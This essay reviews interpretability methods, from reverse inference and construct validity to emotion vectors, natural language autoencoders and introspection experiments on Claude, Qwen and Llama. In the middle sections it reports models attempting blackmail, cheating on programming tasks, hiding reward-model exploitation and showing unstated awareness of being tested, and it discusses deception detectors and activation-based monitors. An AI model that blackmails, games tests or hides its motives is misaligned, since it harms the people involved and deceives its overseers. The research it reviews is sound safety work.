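*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip that engineers understand completely. A simulation of the chip let the researchers record or remove any transistor. In one experiment, they removed transistors one at a time and checked which of three video games would still start. Some removals stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. It would be a mistake to call these "Donkey Kong transistors", because they belong to parts that perform simple operations, such as addition,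 which that game happened to need. Someone who ablates a feature and finds that only lying is affected could make the same mistake by calling it a lying feature. The neuroscience methods found real patterns in the chip but did not recover how it processes information, and more data would not have helped.

Researchers can also build a known mechanism into a neural network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains anything superfluous. Of the six circuits tested, all from earlier papers, those hard-coded into a model met the criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. This is good evidence that the tests can identify a real circuit, but it does not show that a circuit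 that passes is the only one. In the example with A and B, "A only" and "B only" would pass a strict ban on superfluous parts, and the correct answer would fail.

Several tools now make such controls easier to build. Lindner and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so Gupta and colleagues (2024) created InterpBench, a set of networks trained to follow a known circuit with weights more like those of ordinarily trained networks. Mueller and colleagues (2025) included one InterpBench network in MIB, a benchmark that otherwise uses ordinary language models on simple tasks. The ordinary models are weaker controls because researchers know an algorithm that would solve each task, but not whether the model uses it.

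The artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues built were also a positive control. The researchers could tell that their autoencoders missed most of the features only because they knew what the true features were.

A method that succeeds on a network with one mechanism may fail on a network that also has backup mechanisms. A benchmark could test this by using a network with two redundant pathways and giving full marks only to methods that report both.

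### Realism, simplicity and the causal ladder

Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. Many researchers write as if they agree. Méloux and colleagues collected phrases such as "discover the circuit" from well-known papers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so identifiability is a precondition of realism rather than an objection to it. This seems right, and it makes realism a reasonable aim wherever a decisive experiment is available, as it was for A and B. But it doesn't help researchers find that experiment, and in some cases there may not be one. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

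Others would choose the simplest explanation that fits. This works fairly well against underspecification, as when maps are restricted to linear ones, but badly against overdetermination. "A only" and "B only" are equally simple, and since swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, no rule that treats the two alike can choose between them. A preference for small circuits also counts against the correct answer, "A and B". Training does not generally reward a network for having as few working parts as possible, so there is no strong reason to expect the smallest circuit to be the real one.

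Joshi and colleagues would instead limit what researchers claim. They use a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

1. Association. Do certain activations predict refusal? A probe can show this, and it supports the claim that refusal is decodable.
2. Intervention. Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? Patching or steering can show this for the prompts tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.
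3. Counterfactual. On this particular prompt, where the model complied with a harmful request, would a certain change have made it refuse?

Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. To see how often papers overreach, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 code 186 claims from 50 papers, with human oversight. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could imply a higher rung than the method had reached, and 12.4% were two rungs too high. When the team excused phrases that may be mere convention, such as "the circuit", the overall share fell to 47%.

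Those percentages are rough. When seven language models repeated the coding with a fixed prompt, the share of claims they marked as too strong ranged from 34% to 66%. The coding rules also put "encodes" on the third rung, but the paper's checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the first. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers might take the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

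The third rung may also be easier to reach in a neural network than they suggest. A researcher can run the same prompt twice, changing one activation the second time, and see what would have happened, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug. This is harder when the claim is about a concept, because nobody knows exactly which change to the activations would alter the model's "honesty" and nothing else.

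The ladder is a good way to correct claims that don't match their measurements, and it would prevent many exaggerated claims based on probes. But it does not solve non-identifiability, because the evidence for "A only" and the evidence for "B only" both came from ablation, on the second rung. Joshi and colleagues accept this, and treat the failure to single out an answer as a separate gap that can remain even on the right rung.

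None of these responses guarantees a unique explanation, and some researchers doubt that an explanation needs to be unique if it is useful for prediction and control. A researcher who cannot narrow the explanations to one can still report the whole set, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. "Either A or B is enough" is more accurate than "A is the circuit", and an experiment could refute it. The researcher can also safely claim whatever the remaining explanations have in common. If every circuit that reproduces a behaviour contains the same attention head, ablating that head should disrupt the behaviour no matter what else the researcher leaves in place.

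## From an internal signal to a mental state

Researchers who have found the mechanism behind a behaviour still have to decide whether a psychological word describes it. They often use reverse inference, concluding that a mental state is present because an internal signal associated with it is present. For example, pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. But an active amygdala alone does not show that a person is afraid. As *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out, learning, surprise and attention activate it too.

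Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, set out the reasoning in three steps. Brain area Z was active in this study. In other studies, Z was active when people engaged in mental process X. Therefore, the people in this study were engaging in X. This is a logical fallacy unless X is the only process that activates Z. In one of Poldrack's examples, a study of rats found more activity in the striatum, an area linked to reward, when mothers suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

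An invalid deduction can still provide some evidence. By Bayes' rule, observing activity in Z multiplies the odds that X is present by the Bayes factor, P(Z active | X) / P(Z active | not X).

Poldrack applied this to the common inference that people are processing language when Broca's area, on the left side of the brain, is active. The data came from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers.

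| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

Broca's area was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, which gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. If the probability that a task involved language was 50% beforehand, activity in Broca's area raises it to 69%. By convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. Researchers also tend to use reverse inference when they did not design the task to engage the process they are inferring, so the starting probability is often lower. If it starts at 10%, the same activity raises it only to 20%.

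A smaller region was more selective, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Poldrack also suggested raising the starting probability with evidence from behaviour. In a study of moral dilemmas, researchers inferred from brain activity that some dilemmas engaged people's emotions. People also took longer to approve than to reject acts such as pushing someone off a bridge to save others, which suggested emotional conflict without relying on the scan.

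### Defences of reverse inference

Some researchers took Poldrack to have shown that all reverse inference is invalid. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, an fMRI study, calls this view too pessimistic. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* likewise holds that reverse inference is weak when many processes activate the same region, but not wrong in itself. Both papers use the anterior cingulate cortex as an example. Mental conflict, effort, and the gain or loss of rewards all activate it, yet researchers often treated its activity as a sign of conflict.

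Florian Hutzler (2014) defended inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region, on the grounds that researchers know which task the person was doing. The region then has to be selective only among the processes that task might engage, not among everything a brain does. Edouard Machery (2014) proposed asking which of two named hypotheses makes the observed activity more likely. Henson (2006) described a complementary method, forward inference, which uses qualitatively different patterns of activity across the brain to decide between competing theories.

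These are good defences, but all of them require the researcher to name the alternatives. This should be easier with language models than with brains, because a researcher can run a model on a million texts and count how often a feature is active in each kind of text, instead of relying on published studies.

### A deception detector

Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active in 80% of a model's deceptive answers and 5% of its honest ones, and that 1% of its answers are deceptive. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and 9,900 are honest. The feature is active in 80 of the deceptive answers and 495 of the honest ones, so

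P(deceptive | feature active) = 80 / (80 + 495) = 14%

About six out of seven alarms are false, even though the Bayes factor is 16, which counts as strong evidence. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers, 94% of the alarms would be correct, so a developer who tested the feature only on such a set would greatly overestimate how often its alarms are correct in ordinary use. For half the alarms to be correct in ordinary use, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.8%.

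Hutzler's point applies here too. If an auditor looks only at situations in which the model has a reason to lie, and 20% of the answers there are deceptive, the same alarm is correct 80% of the time it goes off. A second detector with the same error rates would also help. If its mistakes were independent of the first one's, then in ordinary use deception would be present 72% of the times both raised an alarm. But two probes trained on the same texts will tend to make the same mistakes.

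The 5% figure also depends on which honest answers the researcher used to measure it. If an assistant at a law firm summarised fraud cases all day, the feature might be active in 40% of its honest answers. If 1% of its answers were deceptive, only 2% of the alarms would be correct. Such a high false alarm rate would also suggest that the feature responds to deception as a topic.

### Construct validity

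Psychologists have the same problem with attributes such as anxiety, which they cannot observe directly. A test has construct validity if it measures the attribute it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that the evidence for this has to come from a network of predictions. An anxiety score, for example, should relate to other observations as a theory of anxiety predicts. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959) added that a test should not correlate strongly with things it is not meant to measure. A new anxiety questionnaire fails this requirement if it predicts reading ability as well as it predicts other measures of anxiety.

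A researcher can build a "desperate" vector by averaging a model's activations over texts about desperate people. This makes it almost certain that the vector will have something to do with text about desperation. Calling it "desperation" requires more evidence:

1. Cases where the word and the state come apart. The vector should be active when a situation is desperate but the text contains no emotional words, and inactive when "desperate" appears in a dictionary entry.
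2. Specificity. The vector should respond differently from vectors for related states, such as fear, sadness and urgency.
3. Effects beyond word choice. Steering along the vector should change what the model does, such as which risks it takes, as well as how anguished its writing sounds.
4. Transfer. The results should hold in settings unlike those used to build the vector.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

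Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) bears on all four. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They fed the stories back through the model and extracted a characteristic vector for each emotion. They conclude that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on human emotions and driven by these internal representations of emotion. They add that the results don't show whether the model feels anything.

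In one test, a user told the model they had taken a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. The researchers changed only the size of the dose. As it rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors therefore respond to more than emotional words, although the "afraid" vector might still just detect danger to the user.

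The emotion vectors also respond to other characters' emotions. In a version of the blackmail scenario described earlier, the "desperate" vector became active while the model read emails in which an executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about his affair. It became active again when the model, playing the email assistant, reasoned about its own situation. Anthropic describes the vectors as tracking whichever emotion is most relevant to what the model is writing or about to write. An active "desperate" vector is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is in that state, unless the researcher can rule out that the vector reflects another character's emotion.

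The evidence on specificity is better. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail 22% of the time, which the released model rarely does. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering towards "anger" also raised it, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail too. If all the unpleasant emotions shared one direction for "something is wrong", their effects should not have differed so much.

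It is less clear whether the vector represents desperation or urgency. It spiked during the model's reasoning about having only seven minutes left, rose after each failed attempt at a programming task, and became active during reasoning about using up its token budget. Testing the vector on a routine form due in seven minutes would distinguish the two, because the form is urgent but nobody would be desperate about it.

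Anthropic chose the "desperate" vector because its activity in the blackmail scenario looked interesting. This was not circular analysis, because the steering experiments then measured something new. But readers could better judge how unusual the vector's effect is if they knew how many of the other 170 vectors, or of a set of random vectors of the same size, raise the blackmail rate as much.

The most convincing result comes from programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. Steering towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, and so did reducing "calm". Reducing "calm" also led to outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and contained no emotional language. This suggests that the vector does more than promote desperate words, since those words should otherwise have appeared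 in the reasoning.

This is also good evidence of transfer, since the vectors came from short stories but affected behaviour in emails and code. When the model had to choose between two activities from a list of 64, it tended to prefer activities that activated positive-emotion vectors, and steering along an emotion vector while it read an option shifted its preference.

The experiments support the claim that Sonnet 4.5 represents desperation and that strengthening this representation makes it act more like a desperate person. To show that desperation caused the original 22% blackmail rate, researchers would have to remove the representation and find that the rate falls.

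### Turning activations into sentences

An emotion vector has a one-word label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that produces several sentences for each activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

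FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − mean activation‖²

Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean activation scores 0. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These formulas don't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To make them readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to focus on what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". A penalty during later training kept the verbalizer close to this style. Some of the mental vocabulary in the descriptions may therefore come from the summaries instead of the activations.

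The researchers used NLAs to look for awareness of testing that Claude Opus 4.6 did not express. They generated descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grader found signs of awareness in any of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", reports such signs in 16% of runs on a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations. The measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness, fell when they steered it away, and generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic.

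Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. Some of the examples support this objection. The phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, but one would expect it from a layout detector. The NLA measure also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Devbunova's control, which uses real requests rewritten in a benchmark's format, would be a useful addition.

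In the blackmail test, the NLA measure detected awareness of being tested less often than the model expressed it in words. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 points from very long responses, but even the descriptions right next to the model's stated suspicions did not mention those suspicions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, since a score of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

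### How anyone would notice a mistake

A reader can check a description's claims about the input against the transcript. In an experiment on rhyming, for instance, the NLA quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different training method that limits the growth of false claims in NLAs for three families of open models.

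The reconstruction score is a poor way to catch mistakes in a description. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state described as active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The words alone may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might barely change the score.

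Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one released NLA, using its reconstructor as the judge. The correct description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than versions of itself with one claim falsified only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it may have done no better than chance. Denamganaï treated the NLA's own descriptions as correct, and any mistakes they already contained would have made the comparison harder.

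Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time in descriptions from another released NLA. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound on the share of claims that the reconstruction depends on, because the method often misses such claims. Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial data and found that the two copies developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. An independently trained reconstructor could not decode them, so swapping in a new reconstructor is one way to detect such codes.

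A transcript can't settle whether a description of the model's reasoning is correct, so someone has to derive a prediction from the description and test it another way. In the rhyming experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet and had to write the second. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end the second with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

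The researchers made a riskier prediction about early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, often before any obvious clue in the message. The researchers suspected that the training data paired messages translated into English with answers left in the original language. They looked for such data and found it.

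Researchers can also test a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on a model they have trained to behave in a known way, so that they can check its output against the right answer. In one such test, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained to exploit flaws in the reward model, which scores answers during training, and to hide this. Anthropic reports that AI agents auditing this model without access to its training data found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts when they had an NLA, and in under 3% when they had only other tools. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) presents more tests of this kind, such as whether an NLA reveals that a hint misled the model. Results on all of these tests improved early in the NLA's training, but further training made some worse.

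These checks are hardest on ordinary commercial models, where people most want to use NLAs. Šekrst and Geld point out that these models have no planted motive to compare with an NLA's description. An auditor who reads that such a model is hiding something still needs a way to test that hypothesis.

### Criticism of mental vocabulary

The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) that programmers gave parts of their code names such as UNDERSTAND. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" because they make it easy to assume that the code does what its name suggests. He proposed renaming a procedure named UNDERSTAND to G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

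The same exercise works for emotion vectors. Suppose we rename the "desperate" vector "vector 112". We still learn that vector 112 becomes more active after each failed attempt, and that adding it makes the model cheat and blackmail more often. But the new name gives readers no reason to guess from their own experience of desperation what else the vector will do.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on whether AI models scheme against their developers with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. In a famous anecdote from that period, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have invented a name for it, or named the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who led a project with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed the video recordings and concluded in 1979 that much of Nim's signing imitated his teachers or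 responded to their prompts. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming, including too much reliance on anecdotes, a readiness to attribute human traits to models, and the lack of a clear theory.

The comparison is a good reason to be cautious about striking NLA descriptions. "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" is an anecdote until researchers report how often such sentences appear and how often they appear in ordinary conversations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. Language models are also easier to study than apes, because researchers can repeat exactly the same situation with one activation changed.

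*Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) accuses interpretability researchers of reification, treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. The essay draws on Stephen Jay Gould's criticism of early IQ research. Psychologists used factor analysis, a method that condenses many correlated measurements into a few numbers, and then treated the main factor as a real thing called intelligence. But factor analysis could also produce a factor from data on oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers. The essay quotes Meehl's remark that in human affairs "everything is correlated with everything".

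The charge is partly fair when applied to how researchers build emotion vectors, because averaging activations over 171 sets of stories will always produce 171 vectors. Anthropic reports that similar emotions have similar vectors, as in human psychology, but stories about fear and terror probably share many words, so this would be likely even if the vectors represented only text. The charge is much weaker against the steering results. Steering with a vector built from short stories made the model cheat at programming, and the averaging did not guarantee that result.

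Weatherby and colleagues also point out that researchers disagree about what internal representations are and how to find them. This disagreement is a good reason to distrust a label that depends on one method, but it does not undermine the evidence from an intervention that has the predicted effect.

### What a psychological word has to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of using such words for machines. One could in principle predict a chess program's next move from its code or the physics of its chips, but it is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for the best move. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance, and in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he held that a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way has beliefs and desires. On this view, researchers may call a model desperate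 if the word helps them predict what it will do. Saying that a particular vector is the model's desperation is a further claim about mechanism, which needs the tests described above.

Some predictions are too easy to justify describing a system in psychological terms. Dennett noted that one could say a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is in the best possible place, but this adds nothing to what people already expect. A psychological term should therefore lead to better predictions than people could make without it.

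First, the interpretation should predict something researchers don't already know about vector 112. Suppose they have the model sell a used car. If the vector represents desperation, steering along it should make the model accept a lower price, and the effect should shrink when a second buyer appears. If it represents text about desperation, the model should talk more about its hardships but hold out for the same price. Researchers couldn't derive these predictions from a list of the vector's past effects on blackmail and cheating.

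A claim based on internal signals should also predict more than a careful reader of the conversation could. Denamganaï argues that a monitor with access to activations can outperform a transcript monitor only on questions the transcript does not settle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score well on all five tasks they used to track their NLAs' progress. Suppose a reader of the conversation can predict which runs will end in cheating, with an AUROC of 0.85. If adding the activity of the "desperate" vector leaves the AUROC at 0.85, the vector has not improved the prediction, though it may still help explain the cheating.

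Finally, the word should predict the model's behavior better than the closest alternatives do. If "under time pressure" predicts the car sales, the blackmail and the cheating just as well as "desperate" does, researchers should use the more modest description, because "desperate" implies many other things that nobody has tested.

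## Case study: can language models introspect?

Language models also apply psychological words to themselves. A model asked what it is thinking about will usually answer fluently, but the answer alone is almost no evidence that it can introspect. The training data contain many descriptions of people examining their own minds, and a model can imitate them whether or not it has any access to its own activations. Even a correct self-description is weak evidence. For example, a model that writes that it is a transformer probably learned the sentence in training rather than by inspecting itself.

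To check a model's self-report, researchers need to know what was in its activations without relying on what it writes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) solved this problem by adding a representation of a known concept to the activations.

### Concept injection

The experiment, on Anthropic's Claude models, has four steps:

1. Choose a word, such as "bread". Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same request about other words. The difference is a vector, v.
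2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. On injection trials, replace the residual stream h at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength, from just before the question to the end of the answer. On control trials, change nothing.
4. Have another language model grade the answer. It is a success only if the model reports an injected thought and then names the right word, in that order.

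The order matters because the injection also makes the model write about bread. A model that has already written "bread" twice could work out from its own text that something is odd.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, with the layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials. The 20% is probably a little too high, because Lindsey chose the layer and strength by their results. Guessing can't explain it, though, because a model that guessed would rarely name the right word.

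Lindsey sets four requirements for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and the state it describes must have helped cause it. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, and it must have registered the state internally before describing it. This fourth requirement is the hardest to test. Suppose an injection makes the word "love" more likely. If asked what it is thinking about, the model might begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because that is now the most likely word, so its answer would be correct even though it had noticed nothing. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model detected a thought, because answering "yes" takes a step beyond producing the word. He treats success as indirect evidence for the fourth requirement and does not claim to have demonstrated it.

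Some of Lindsey's controls tested simpler explanations. Injections did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". The model might also have claimed to detect a thought only as a pretext for talking about bread, so he tried a prompt that let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%. But when he left out the explanation of the experiment and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

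In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that it was an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through the model, so it probably relies on a different mechanism from the one in the first experiment.

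Lindsey lists several limitations. He used few prompt templates, models never encounter injections in training, and a vector may represent concepts other than the one it is labeled with. Details in the answers, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", may be made up.

### A push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by measuring the model's score for the token "YES" minus its score for "NO". Without an injection, this gap was −3.96 for the question about injected thoughts. A strong injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19, to −0.77. Relative to the baseline, the model seemed to detect injections with 97% accuracy, although "NO" was still the more likely answer. But the same injection also raised the gap by 3.22 on factual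 questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical (r = 0.999).

Lindsey's control could have missed such a shift because he counted answers instead of measuring their probabilities. If the logit gap between "yes" and "no" starts at −10, a rise of 5 takes the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to 0.7%, which a count would probably miss. If the gap starts at −2, the same rise takes the probability from 12% to 95%.

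A later reanalysis of 14 open models found that, on average, injections shifted scores on the detection question no more than on the factual ones, although the difference ranged from about −3 to +4 between models. Injections also tended to weaken confident "yes" answers, so they may make answers more uncertain rather than favour "yes". When the question named a concept, injections raised the probability of "yes" by about the same amount whether or not that concept was the injected one. The reanalysis included no Claude models, so it doesn't show whether the same explanation holds for Lindsey's original result.

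A push towards "yes" or a loss of certainty can't explain the other half of Hahami and colleagues' findings. They injected a vector into one of ten sentences and had the model fill in that sentence's number. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers injected the vector in later layers.

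After an injection at layer 2, every attention head in the next layer increased its attention to the disturbed sentence more than to any other. The model may therefore be choosing whichever sentence stands out. Researchers could test this by asking the model which sentence is most interesting and checking whether it picks the same one.

### Detecting without identifying

Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett (2025) described another way a report can be right for the wrong reason, which they call causal bypassing. The intervention produces both the internal state and the report, but the report does not depend on the state. For example, a drug that made people angry and separately made them say "I'm angry" would produce accurate reports from people who had not consulted their feelings. Causal bypassing could explain how a model names the injected word, because a bread vector directly makes "bread"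 more likely. It less easily explains how a model detects that something was injected, because a bread vector has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) scored detection and identification separately. They tested two of the largest open models on 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
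|---|---|---|
| False alarms in control runs | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Highest rate of correct identification | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

These rates are averages over several injection strengths and exclude incoherent answers. There were no false alarms in thirty control runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%, but that is far below Qwen's detection rate.

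Even without an injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess a default word.

The wrong guesses are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Under the grading instructions, any guess in the same "semantic neighborhood" as the injected concept counted as correct, so "weather" would pass for "lightning". Guesses that resembled the concept were therefore rarely marked wrong, which partly explains why the wrong guesses don't resemble it. The 13.9% is also higher than it would be under stricter grading.

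Three other experiments support the conclusion without relying on that comparison. When the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the concept word, identification improved more than detection at every layer. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it reported detection about as often, but mentioned the concept less when the injection was in the later layers. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. One would expect this if the injection gradually steers the model towards the right word after it has answered "yes".

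Their controls also show how readily an injected model agrees with odd claims. At one setting, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the detection rate at that layer, but some of the apparent detections probably come from the same readiness to say "yes" to strange questions in this format.

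In another control, the researchers injected a vector into Qwen while asking whether somebody had injected a thought into a different model. At some early layers, Qwen said "yes" much less often than when asked about itself. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt, and when they put the question about Qwen itself into a similarly long prompt, the rate of "yes" fell too. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, Qwen said "yes" much more often than in the long one, though often still less than when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald now say they are less confident that Qwen has direct access. They found the problem by severely testing their own explanation against a rival.

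### Two results from one model

A separate attempt to repeat Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B produced no successes in 400 injection trials and no false alarms in 80 controls. Its success rate is not directly comparable with the 31.7% in the table. In the failed attempt, an answer counted as a success only if it met all of Lindsey's criteria, including naming the right concept. The 31.7% includes every coherent claim to detect a thought, even if the model then named the wrong concept, such as "apple".

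The layers also differed. The failed attempt injected mostly at layer 84, following Lindsey's two-thirds rule, and never before layer 70. At layer 80, Lederman and Mahowald's rate of correct identification was 0.7%. At that rate, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time, and more often once incoherent answers count as failures. The failed attempt also used two concepts and a compressed copy of the model. It is good evidence that Lindsey's strict result does not replicate easily in other large models, but weak evidence about whether Llama can detect an injection at all.

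### Asking after the injection has stopped

In most of these experiments, the injection continues while the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead injected a concept only while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked the model about it, so the model had to rely on activations stored from earlier tokens.

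With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. Using the logit lens, the researchers found a strong signal for "yes" around layer 60 of 64, but the last few layers weakened it. A researcher who looked only at the model's answers to the plain question would have missed that signal.

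The probability of "yes" on factual control questions with an obvious answer shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, but this comparison has the weakness described above. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 80. The same multiplication would raise a control question that started at 0.001% to only 0.08%.

A second test avoids this problem, because a general push towards "yes" could not lead the model to the right concept. The researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read off which number it favoured near the last layer. They measured the result by mutual information, which would be 3.17 bits for perfect identification and 0 for guessing. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

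Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injected concept may persist in the stored activations and influence the choice without the model detecting that it was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and note that the mutual information was highest under a prompt where detection was at chance. Their model also did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as a change to its weights, so it probably cannot identify what the researchers did to it. Prompts that help one model may also harm another. The explanatory document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

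### The mechanism in one model

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a study Lindsey co-supervised, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that produce the reports. They found features they call gates, which promote the answer "no" by default. Hundreds of thousands of weaker features, called evidence carriers, become more active as an injection grows stronger, and they suppress the gates. With enough suppression, the model stops answering "no".

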